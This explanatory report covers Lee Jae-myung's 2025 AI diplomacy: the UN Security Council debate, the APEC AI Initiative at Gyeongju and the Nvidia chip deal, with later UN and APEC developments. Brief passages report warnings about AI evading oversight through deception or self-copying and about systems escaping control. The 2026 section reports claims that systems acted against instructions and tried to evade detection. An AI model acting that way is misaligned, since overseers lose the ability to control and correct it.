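# Lee Jae-myung's AI diplomacy: the UN Security Council debate, the APEC summit in Gyeongju and the Nvidia agreement

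## Why did AI become a subject of Lee Jae-myung's diplomacy in 2025?

Lee Jae-myung has been president of South Korea since 4 June 2025. That autumn, artificial intelligence was a subject of his diplomacy on three occasions. On 24 September he chaired a debate on AI at the United Nations Security Council in New York, the UN body responsible for international peace and security. On 31 October, in the Korean city of Gyeongju, he stood beside the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips AI runs on, as the company announced more than 260,000 processors for Korea. The next day, also in Gyeongju, the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, adopted an AI initiative that Korea had sought.

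AI became a subject of Lee's diplomacy partly because Korea held a Security Council seat and chaired APEC in 2025, and he took office in time to use both. He had also campaigned for president on AI, with a program that already had an international component, and he inherited AI diplomacy that his predecessor's government had begun.

### What Lee wanted from AI at home

Lee made his name in local government, as mayor of Seongnam from 2010, where his welfare projects drew attention, and as governor of Gyeonggi Province from 2018 to 2021. He narrowly lost the 2022 presidential election to Yoon Suk Yeol, according to Harici's *Lee Jae-myung inaugurated as South Korea's new president*. Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law in December 2024 cut his presidency short. Lee won the early election of 3 June 2025 as the Democratic Party's candidate and took office the next morning. In his inaugural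 address, he promised "massive investment" in AI and semiconductors, according to the full text in Bizhankook's *President Lee Jae-myung Inaugurated*.

AI was Lee's opening campaign theme. On 14 April 2025, in his first official appearance after declaring his candidacy, he visited FuriosaAI, a Korean designer of AI chips. The same day he published an "AI Policy Statement" on Facebook, promising in its heading to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Visits Puriosa AI for First Schedule After Candidacy* lists his pledges, including an "era of 100 trillion won AI investment" (about $70 billion), AI colleges at regional universities and a national project called "Everyone's AI". Platum's *South Korean Opposition Leader Pledges $75 Billion for AI Development* reports that he also promised at least 50,000 advanced processors and free access to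 AI tools for every citizen. His plan involved other countries from the start. He proposed a joint global investment fund, and partnerships with Pacific, Indian and Middle Eastern nations that would create a digital population of one billion users.

At the same time, Lee promised an "AI basic society". "Basic society" is his name for a much larger welfare state. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Building 'basic society' and restoring democracy* (2025) describes a package of guaranteed income from birth to retirement, more public health care and housing, and a four-and-a-half-day working week. Lee said the existing safety net had holes and that he wanted a "safety mat" instead, but he had not said how he would pay for it.

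In a video discussion with AI experts in March 2025, Lee argued that if the public held a share of the productivity gains from AI, all citizens could live partly off them. His example, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*, was a Korean company like Nvidia that was 30 percent publicly owned, which would let the state rely less on taxes. In the same discussion, he said he wanted everyone to be able to use generative AI for free. An AI basic society, then, is one in which everyone can use AI and receives part of the wealth it creates.

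The term is still loosely defined. *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026), a speech that Lee's office published in English, describes an "AI Universal Basic Society" as one that guarantees citizens' fundamental rights, from education to healthcare, more soundly than before and leaves no one behind, including small businesses. The speech does not mention public shareholding. Lee said only that Korea was "actively deliberating on a new model of distribution" and that no country had a complete answer yet.

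A top-three place was an ambitious aim for Korea, and in practice it meant leading every country except the United States and China, which were far ahead. According to 장's *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper on the government's AI program, Korea produced one "notable" AI model in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China, and its private AI investment of $1.3 billion was about one-eightieth of the American figure. Demand was stronger. The paper reports that 51.8 percent of Korean workers used generative AI for their jobs, roughly twice the American share.

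Funding was the weak point of Lee's domestic AI plan. According to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*, the science ministry planned in June 2025 to spend about 16 trillion won on AI over five years, which it said would help bring about the 100 trillion won in investment. Experts had already told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans* (2025), that even half of the 100 trillion would be hard to spend within one presidential term without a workable source of funds. Moon Jeong-hoon, an engineering professor at Yonsei University, said the government would have to bring in private and even foreign capital. The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung’s AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) also raised a shortage of talent. If these critics were right, Lee's plan depended on foreign money, which gave him good reason to talk about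 AI on his trips abroad.

By September 2025, international engagement was an official part of Lee's AI policy. On 8 September, sixteen days before the Security Council debate, he launched a National AI Strategy Committee and called the top-three goal a "core survival strategy", as translated in Financial News' *President Lee* (2025). He warned that if Korea hesitated, it would face technological dependency, industrial decline and deeper inequality. The committee's program had two domestic pillars and a third that committed Korea to contributing to a "global AI basic society", according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the resulting national AI action plan. The government's list of 123 national tasks from the same month also includes a "global AI initiative" under the task of building an AI basic society at home, according to the entry reproduced in 김's *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026). Lee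 was therefore deliberately using a domestic slogan in his diplomacy.

### Why governments compete for GPUs

The 50,000 processors in Lee's pledge were GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first developed these chips to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that work side by side. This design suits AI because training or running a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many of those multiplications at once. To train a leading model, developers link tens of thousands of GPUs in a data center and run them for weeks or months.

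The number of GPUs in a country therefore limits how large a model its companies and universities can train, and how many people they can serve with it. Supply is tight and very concentrated. Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the US government restricts where sellers may ship them. A country without its own GPUs can rent computing power from foreign cloud companies, but those companies control price and access.

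Korean firms make an essential component of the AI processors that Korea itself must wait its turn to buy. SK Hynix leads the world in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Samsung is a leader in memory chips generally.

Lee also wanted sovereign AI, the industry's term for models and computing capacity that a country controls itself. Opponents asked why Korea should build its own models when good foreign ones exist. At the launch of a data center project in Ulsan in June 2025, he answered that this was like telling Koreans to stop farming because Vietnam has plenty of cheap rice, a remark Financial News used as the headline of *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025). The comparison is a good argument for security of supply, but a weaker answer to Kwak Gyu-tae, a professor at Soonchunhyang University, who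 told Korea JoongAng Daily that Korea was already behind in foundational AI and should settle for following fast. Lee's pursuit of sovereign AI also began with a very large purchase from an American company.

### What Yoon's government left behind

Korea had been active in AI diplomacy for more than a year when Lee took office. In May 2024 it co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom. The summit was a follow-up to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired the online leaders' session, China Daily reported. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and supports cooperation among national AI safety institutes.

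At the ministers' session, 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that described the dangers in more detail. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints both texts, neither of which China signed. The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They also said that countries should share the benefits of AI equitably, so Lee's later theme had a precedent in Yoon's summit.

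South Korea and the Netherlands also started REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which met in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in September 2024. The Seoul summit ended with a "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), sums up the blueprint's principles: militaries should comply with international law when they use AI, humans should stay responsible and appropriately involved, and the systems should be reliable and easier to explain.

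The Blueprint has no legal force. Joyce Lee's Reuters report *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* said that China, which had endorsed the milder Hague text a year earlier, did not support this one. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, argued that the document would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it.

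The two governments then went to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Government of the Netherlands, in *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), called their joint text the first UN resolution on military AI. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to the UN library's record of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The resolution won far broader support than either Seoul meeting had, but its text was more modest. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to decommissioning, and encouraged states to keep talking. It did not address civilian AI. Its only firm instruction was for the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back, which he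 did in 2025.

Korea's domestic law on AI also predates Lee. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. "Basic" here means a framework law and is unrelated to the basic society. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the industry with baseline duties on safety and transparency, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, noted a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines. By August 2026 lawmakers had filed nine new amendment bills, some to tighten safety rules and others to loosen labeling rules, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

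### Two chairs in one autumn

Lee did not choose when South Korea would chair the Security Council or APEC. In June 2023, the General Assembly elected the country to a non-permanent Security Council seat for 2024 and 2025. In *ROK Elected as Non-permanent Member of UN Security Council for 2024-25 Term* (2023), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named cybersecurity and climate security as the emerging issues it hoped to raise, but did not mention AI.

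The Council presidency rotates monthly among members in alphabetical order (The Korea Times, 2025), and Korea's turn came in September 2025. Heads of government gather in New York that month for the General Assembly, so Lee could preside himself. According to his spokesperson, no Korean president had chaired an open debate of the Council before.

The country chairing the Security Council can choose a theme and build a large meeting around it, and Korea chose AI. In *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, Korea's ambassador to the UN, Jihoon Cha (2025), called the debate the "signature event" of the month and cited the Seoul Summit, REAIM and resolution 79/239 as Korea's record on AI. An open debate is a Council meeting at which states outside the 15 members may also speak if they register in advance. Invited experts brief the room, and delegations then read out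 statements, which Cha asked them to keep to three minutes.

The Council is the only UN body that can bind member states, but to do so it must adopt a resolution, which takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. An open debate need not lead to a resolution, and Cha's stated purpose was for states to "exchange views". A government that chairs such a debate gains attention and some influence over how others frame the issue, but it cannot oblige them to act.

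Korea also chaired APEC in 2025, a role that rotates every year. The host leads officials from all the member economies as they prepare decisions in the months before the annual leaders' meeting, which gives it time to work a subject into the final text. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 21 members can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Because the United States and China are both members, the wording tends toward what both can accept.

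APEC's agreements are voluntary. It describes itself as the only intergovernmental group that works to reduce trade barriers without legally binding obligations, and a member that ignores a leaders' statement breaks no treaty. The forum also has little money. Its members contribute a total of $5 million a year, which funds the secretariat in Singapore and various projects. Anything more expensive requires a member to pay for it, as Korea promised to do for the Asia-Pacific AI Center, a body for training and information-sharing that it proposed at Gyeongju.

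## What did Lee tell the Security Council about AI, and how did other states respond?

Lee told the Security Council that AI could bring either prosperity or a dystopia, and that the outcome would depend on whether countries agreed on common norms for using it. He did not propose a treaty, an institution or a limit on what developers may build. Most other speakers wanted some form of international cooperation on AI. The United States rejected global governance of AI outright, Russia said the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, and the debate ended without a decision.

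### What Korea asked the Council to discuss

Before Korea's debate, the Council had held only two formal meetings on AI, a briefing under the British presidency in July 2023 and another under the American presidency in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Korea's was the first open debate on the subject, so any UN member could ask to speak.

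In the concept note attached to his letter, Cha gave the debate three aims. States were to discuss how to get the most benefit from AI at the least risk to peace, describe their own approaches to responsible use, including in their armed forces, and consider what part the Council should play. The note then put four questions to them:

- How can states use AI, and guide its development, to advance peace and security?
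- How can the Council help ensure that its use in peace operations, conflict prevention and early warning complies with international law?
- What are the most urgent risks from misuse, and how can the Council address them?
- How can the Council reinforce the work of other UN and international initiatives?

The note's question about risks covers only misuse. Elsewhere the note mentions "unintended consequences", but its examples of harm are disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of new weapons of mass destruction, all of which require a person with bad intentions. It gives no example of an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Lee's speech placed a similar emphasis on misuse.

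### Lee's speeches in New York

Lee first raised AI at the UN that week in a short passage of his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September, the day before the debate. In *Address by His Excellency Lee Jae Myung* (Lee, 2025), he said that cyberattacks now threatened national security, so countries had to confront "invisible enemies" as well as visible ones. He warned that countries would end up in a dystopia of inequality and human rights abuses if they let AI drag them along, but said that by acting early they could use its productivity gains to build prosperity and even strengthen direct democracy.

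His remarks to the press before the debate were more ambitious. He said the UN's main concern at its founding 80 years earlier had been how to manage the new threat of nuclear weapons, and that the threats from AI now called for new governance too. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Security Council Open Debate* reports that he promised Korea would help develop it. His history is slightly inaccurate, since governments signed the UN Charter some weeks before the first nuclear test, but the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, did set up a commission on atomic energy. Governments later added treaties and international inspectors. Anyone who took the comparison seriously might have expected Lee to propose something similar for AI.

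Lee spoke for Korea after three invited briefers. He began by quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who said that AI is like "a very cute tiger cub". Lee said the cub might grow into a predator that devours us or into a beloved companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. He then compared AI to a knife, which brings joy in the hands of a chef and harm in the hands of a robber.

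These comparisons suggest different dangers. A grown tiger may attack even someone who raised it kindly, while a knife is only as dangerous as the person holding it. Lee acknowledged that AI might soon "judge and decide for itself like a human being", which fits the tiger comparison, but in the next sentence he called it a tool, and he treated it as one for most of the speech.

Lee said AI could help countries overcome low growth and high prices and improve health, food supplies and education if they used it well. He warned that if they were unprepared, the gap between countries with AI and those without it could become a "silicon curtain", a worse division than the Iron Curtain that split Europe during the Cold War.

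Lee said that because AI now helps determine a country's economic and military power, it was neither possible nor realistic to reverse progress as the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, had tried to do. The only wise course, he said, was to compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. He did not say what a government should do when these aims conflict, which is the hard case for any international agreement on AI. For example, a safety rule might slow down a country's own companies but not their foreign rivals.

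Lee was fairly positive about military AI. He said it was making intelligence, surveillance, logistics and planning more precise, and that it could help the world monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction and deliver humanitarian aid faster. He also warned of an "AI-driven arms race". He asked the Council to reassess the security landscape and seek "new collective responses", but didn't name any. He closed with Korea's record on AI, the text Korea was seeking at APEC and his domestic slogan of an AI basic society.

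### Where Lee placed the danger

Lee said that if AI threatened humanity and led to its "downfall", as many experts warn, the cause would probably be a failure to establish common global norms. "Downfall" comes from the English version in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, a translation of the Korean text, uses "extinction".

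A downfall could mean the collapse of a civilization, while extinction means that nobody survives. The newspaper's translation is not authoritative (it misnames the tiger "Duffy"), but "extinction" is closer to the warning AI researchers have given. Listeners who heard only the English may have missed how grave a risk Lee was describing.

In both versions, the cause is that governments fail to agree on rules. Lee also spoke of AI escaping human control, but the results he listed were disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which people already carry out and AI would make easier. He did not describe an AI system that pursues its own goals and resists correction, which is what researchers usually mean by loss of control.

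One of the briefers had just described that danger to the Council. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. He said that on current trends some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, but that researchers had not yet found a way to build systems that are sure to be harmless. He named three risks:

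- A few companies, countries or individuals could use advanced AI to gain disproportionate economic, political or military power.
- Criminals or terrorists could use it to develop biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation.
- AI systems could be misaligned, meaning that they do not act as people intend. At the extreme, they could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and put all of humanity at risk.

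Bengio said governments should plan for the last possibility even if it was unlikely. He asked for much more research on AI that is safe by design, and for more government oversight of companies' private decisions. He also supported international bans on unacceptable AI uses and behavior, known as red lines, which more than 200 experts and public figures had called for that week. Countries that do not trust each other would need a way to check compliance, as they do with nuclear weapons, so he wanted investment in hardware and software to verify an agreement.

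If Bengio is right, Lee's diagnosis is incomplete. A country could accept every norm on responsible use and still lose control of an AI system, because nobody knows how to make it reliably follow instructions. Norms would prevent this only if they also limited what developers may build. Such limits would be consistent with what Lee said, since banning one dangerous type of system would not reverse technological progress in general. But he did not call for such a ban, although ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had already planned to identify risk thresholds.

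Lee had more in common with Yejin Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who grew up in South Korea. Choi told the Council that AI developers had relied too heavily on scaling (training ever larger models with more data and computing power), which had left the most advanced systems in the hands of a few companies in a few countries. She wanted smaller models that learn from far less data, somewhat as children do, and that work well in languages other than English. She asked governments to fund risky research and to share datasets and computing power with countries that lack them. Her proposals would help put Lee's phrase "AI for all" into practice, though his domestic program, with its pledge of 50,000 processors, relied heavily on scaling.

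The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the most specific requests. He set out four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, protection against AI-generated deception in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Under the first, he called for a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He also said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and he urged states to start a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI more broadly.

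### How other states answered

The United States disagreed most sharply. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said his government "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. According to the United Nations' press summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he argued that broad overregulation would encourage centralization, stifle innovation and make AI more likely to be used "for tyranny and conquest". He also said that ideological fixations on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" endangered progress.

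Kratsios has a point that a global regulator could itself concentrate power, and concentration of power was one of Bengio's three worries. But that is an argument about the remedy, and calling existential risk an ideological fixation does not answer Bengio's technical claim that nobody can reliably control the most advanced systems. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the United States had changed its position in less than a year, having itself convened the Council's previous meeting on AI.

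Lee and Kratsios agreed that countries should not try to stop AI's progress, but they differed on whether competition needed common rules. Lee had asked for norms, which is much less than centralized control, but even that may have been more than Washington would accept. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the American think tank CSIS reads Kratsios's remarks at the UN that week as skeptical even of voluntary agreements.

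By contrast, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and warned that AI could lead states to miscalculate or to escalate a conflict unintentionally. He called for resilience, by which he meant learning to use these systems and embedding them safely in society.

China accepted the idea of global governance of AI and wanted the UN at its center. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, urged states to reach a consensus on it and to steer AI toward inclusiveness. China's position was closer to Lee's than was that of the United States, Korea's ally.

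Russia directly criticized Korea's approach. Its representative denied that the Council had a mandate on AI, called the 2024 Seoul summit exclusive and asked who decides what is "responsible". Russia also held to its older argument that the Council would duplicate work being done elsewhere, such as the talks on autonomous weapons that a group of governmental experts has held in Geneva for years.

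The charge of exclusivity is fair for the AI Seoul Summit, whose main declaration had few signatories, but not for Korea's work on military AI. Korea and the Netherlands took that work to the full General Assembly, where a large majority supported resolution 79/239. The resolution also partly answers the question of who decides what counts as responsible use. It affirms that international law applies to military AI, which makes existing law the minimum standard, though states still disagree about how to apply that law to particular weapons.

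But the same resolution supports Russia's argument about duplication. If a body in which every country has a vote was already dealing with military AI, Korea had to explain what a 15-member Council could add. Korea's answer, in Cha's concept note, was that the Council could raise awareness of security risks that fall outside the scope of other UN bodies. This is a reasonable argument for holding a debate, though it gives little support for having the Council write rules.

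Several governments wanted a Council role between the two. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked for regular briefings from the Secretary-General on AI developments that affect peace and security, and for the Council to consider AI risks when it discusses civilians, aid and peace operations. France supported Council discussion but cautioned that it should complement other processes, including the series of AI summits. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, went further and said the Council could lead work on rules for AI in armed conflict.

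Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that in that year's fighting between India and Pakistan, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. He argued that AI makes it politically easier to use force and leaves leaders less time to decide to step back.

Unequal access to AI was a central concern for the Council's three African members. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the world's capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, recalled what slavery and gunpowder had done to Africans and called for a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries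 and private companies could do. Lee used the phrase "silicon curtain" to describe the same gap. In his speech, he offered these countries shared principles but did not commit Korea to giving them money or computing power.

### What the UN has done since

Over three days, 83 speakers took part in the debate, according to *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Council adopted no text on AI. The ministry credits Korea with leading three resolutions that month, on sanctions in Sudan, missing persons in Iraq and Kuwait, and a force to suppress gangs in Haiti. Korea's term on the Council ended three months later, so it could not pursue AI there as a member in 2026.

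The General Assembly had already created more durable institutions. On 26 August 2025, four weeks before Lee's debate, it set the terms for a scientific panel on AI with 40 independent members and for an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents a report. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). The United States remained opposed, and in February 2026 Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

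The Council has continued to discuss AI but has had some difficulty agreeing on wording. In September 2026 its members were due to adopt their first statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly because of language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

On 23 September 2026, almost exactly a year after Lee's debate, France used its own presidency to hold a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Bengio returned, now as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke. Loss of control was much more prominent than in Lee's debate. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio said that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade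 detection, and he asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

The company heads were more specific about safeguards than Lee had been. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways to verify each other's compliance.

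The governments' positions had changed less. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus. China again called for cooperation. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the American and Chinese positions in much the same terms as a year earlier.

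The Council met again on 24 November 2026 to discuss AI and drones in war. Guterres told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to a later installment of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE*. He had set 2026 as the target year for a binding ban on such weapons.

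## What did the APEC economies agree on AI at Gyeongju?

At Gyeongju, the leaders of the 21 APEC economies adopted a voluntary five-year program to spread the use of AI, train people for it, and attract investment in the data centers and power supplies it needs. The program sets no common rules on how companies should build AI or how states should use it. Five weeks earlier, Lee had told the Security Council in New York that a failure to agree on such rules could lead to humanity's downfall. He had also said that everyone should share in AI's benefits, which is the goal the program addresses.

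### How the proposal reached the leaders

Korea put AI on APEC's agenda before Lee became president. When APEC trade ministers met in Jeju in May 2025, while Lee was still campaigning, they discussed using AI to speed up customs and other trade procedures. In August, two months after he took office, Korea hosted APEC's digital and AI ministers in Incheon. By September, Korea wanted APEC's leaders to issue a text on AI, and Lee mentioned this goal in his Security Council speech.

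On 29 October, Lee told executives at the APEC CEO Summit, a business conference held alongside the leaders' meeting, that Korea would propose an AI initiative under the slogan "AI for all". Two days later, Nvidia announced that it would supply processors to Korea. In the leaders' session on 1 November, Lee called for a "global AI basic society", extending his domestic slogan to the rest of the world. Manila Bulletin (2025) reports that he linked "AI for All" to the region's shared goal of using technology to create opportunities for every citizen.

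The leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative that day. MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative* (2025) credits Korea with the proposal.

They also issued the Gyeongju Declaration, the meeting's main statement, which deals mostly with trade and growth. In its second paragraph, the leaders described both AI and demographic change as developments with "profound and long-term implications" for their economies (APEC, 2025). The sentence does not specify whether those implications are good or bad.

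### What the leaders adopted

The AI Initiative covers 2026 to 2030 and is a separate document of a few pages, which APEC (2025) published in full. Its three objectives are economic growth through AI innovation, wider participation in the AI transition, and investment in the energy and infrastructure that AI requires. Under these, the leaders set three goals with twelve actions.

- **AI transformation (four actions).** Members review their own readiness for AI and its impact on them, bring governments, companies and others together, exchange policies and best practices, and keep working to make AI secure and reliable.
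- **Capacity at all levels (five actions).** Members introduce AI into public services and train officials, help small businesses adopt it, retrain workers, teach the general public basic digital skills, and cooperate to close the gaps between economies.
- **Investment in infrastructure (three actions).** Governments upgrade digital networks in an energy-efficient way, encourage companies to invest in AI infrastructure and to use AI to manage power systems, and discuss joint investments with business.

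Four of the twelve actions begin with "encourage". The reviews of readiness and impact are voluntary, so a government could skip them without breaking any commitment. Each government carries out its own review, and no outside body grades its policy. A government that finds it lacks trained officials, for example, could look to other members for programs to copy.

Two clauses protect members that want to set their own AI policies. In the first, the leaders acknowledged "member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies". In the second, which is in the last paragraph, they promised to respect "flexible implementation approaches and varying developmental contexts". A government with strict AI laws and one with none can therefore both say they are carrying out the Initiative.

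The economies' firmest commitment is to report on their progress. Two APEC working groups, on the digital economy and on telecommunications, are to review it at a joint meeting every year, with a final review in 2030. Their findings go to senior officials as part of an existing annual report. But the leaders set no targets for the number of people trained, the money invested or anything else, so the reviewers can list what members have done but have no agreed way to judge whether it was enough.

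This looseness probably made agreement easier. Even China, which had stayed out of the AI Seoul Summit's texts, and the United States, which opposed global governance of AI, accepted the Initiative. That was a diplomatic success for Korea as chair, though a modest one, because the text required neither country to change its policy.

The leaders' text also reflects Lee's idea of an AI basic society, although it does not use the phrase. In introducing the goal on capacity, the leaders spoke of "a society where everyone benefits from technological advancements", which they proposed to reach through skills and access. They did not take up Lee's idea of public shareholding.

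### Where Lee's warnings went

The Initiative does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance" or "regulation". The closest language is in the action on secure and reliable adoption, in which the leaders agreed to continue efforts to enhance "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability".

The twelve actions are better evidence than a word count, which is a crude test because security and reliability also make an AI system safer. None of the actions calls for a government to test an advanced model before release, report accidents or forbid a dangerous use. The ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit had at least planned to set risk thresholds.

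The leaders mentioned "responsible use" once, under the action on consumers, where they encouraged efforts to raise "public awareness on responsible use of AI". They expected this to strengthen consumers' confidence in AI products. In New York, Lee had asked states to uphold responsible use as a principle, which made it a duty of governments and their armed forces rather than something for the public to learn about.

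Much of the Initiative, however, deals with the "silicon curtain" that Lee warned of. The leaders agreed to work on gaps in AI capacity, to support small firms and to encourage projects that use local languages and knowledge.

The warnings may be missing because APEC is an economic forum. Its digital economy officials would carry out the text, so it was never likely to cover autonomous weapons or arms races. The need for consensus may also have kept the warnings out, since the United States had just dismissed existential risk at the UN. Some evidence suggests that the United States influenced the leaders' texts at Gyeongju, but only on trade. Analysts told Gulf Daily News that Washington's views were visible in the declaration, which, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization.

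Neither explanation proves that anyone removed a passage on AI safety. Korea may have asked for one and lost it in the negotiations, or it may never have asked. Lee himself emphasized "AI for all" that week, so the second possibility deserves as much weight as the first.

### Xi's proposal and the American position

China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted a much more ambitious idea at the same meeting. In his closing remarks, he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Gulf Daily News. His premier, Li Qiang, had already suggested such a body at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

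Korea had asked APEC members to share skills and information through the existing forum. Xi proposed a new international organization that other governments would have to join and that would give China, as its sponsor, a prominent place in AI diplomacy. The leaders did not mention his proposal in the AI Initiative.

Donald Trump met Lee and Xi in Korea that week but left on 30 October, the day before the leaders' meeting opened, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, represented the United States there. Trump's absence made Xi more prominent but did not change the American position on AI. The objections Kratsios had raised in New York clearly applied to the kind of organization Xi described.

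The Initiative suited smaller economies because they could take part without choosing between American chips and Chinese models, and whatever they thought of Xi's organization.

### What APEC did with the Initiative in 2026

China, which had its own plans for AI cooperation, took over as APEC chair for 2026, the Initiative's first year. It kept Korea's text and built on it. China called on members to work together on frontier technologies, make their technical standards compatible and share the benefits fairly when it presented its priorities for the year, according to Scoop's *China Unveils APEC 2026 Theme And Priorities In Shenzhen*.

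The digital and AI ministers met again in July 2026 under China's minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng. In their joint statement (APEC, 2026), they listed carrying out the Initiative as one of the ways they would pursue APEC's long-term goals.

China also hosted a High-Level Forum on AI in Chengdu on 24 July. In APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), the members promised to implement the Initiative further and encouraged each other to share experience to "foster responsible development". According to an APEC news release (2026), the first of the statement's four priorities is "the secure development and deployment of AI", and another is the responsible adoption of AI applications. At Gyeongju, the leaders had applied the word "responsible" only to the public's use of AI. The Chengdu statement went slightly further by applying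 it to development as well, though it came from a forum and not from the leaders.

Before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, there were signs they might go further. China was seeking support for an APEC statement that would link wider use of AI with safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). On 17 November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI and were focusing on safe deployment and responsible application, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The headline of Stan (2026), *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, made the stronger claim that the consensus covered safe use.

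The texts that the leaders issued two days later do not support that headline. The statement on technology that they endorsed was about jobs. In the Chinese text published by Xinhua, the leaders promised retraining, better digital skills and stronger protection of workers' rights. The text mentions AI only in the title of the Gyeongju initiative, which the leaders acknowledged as earlier work, and the only safety it mentions is health and safety at work. If this was the statement China had sought support for, it no longer contained the safeguards on AI.

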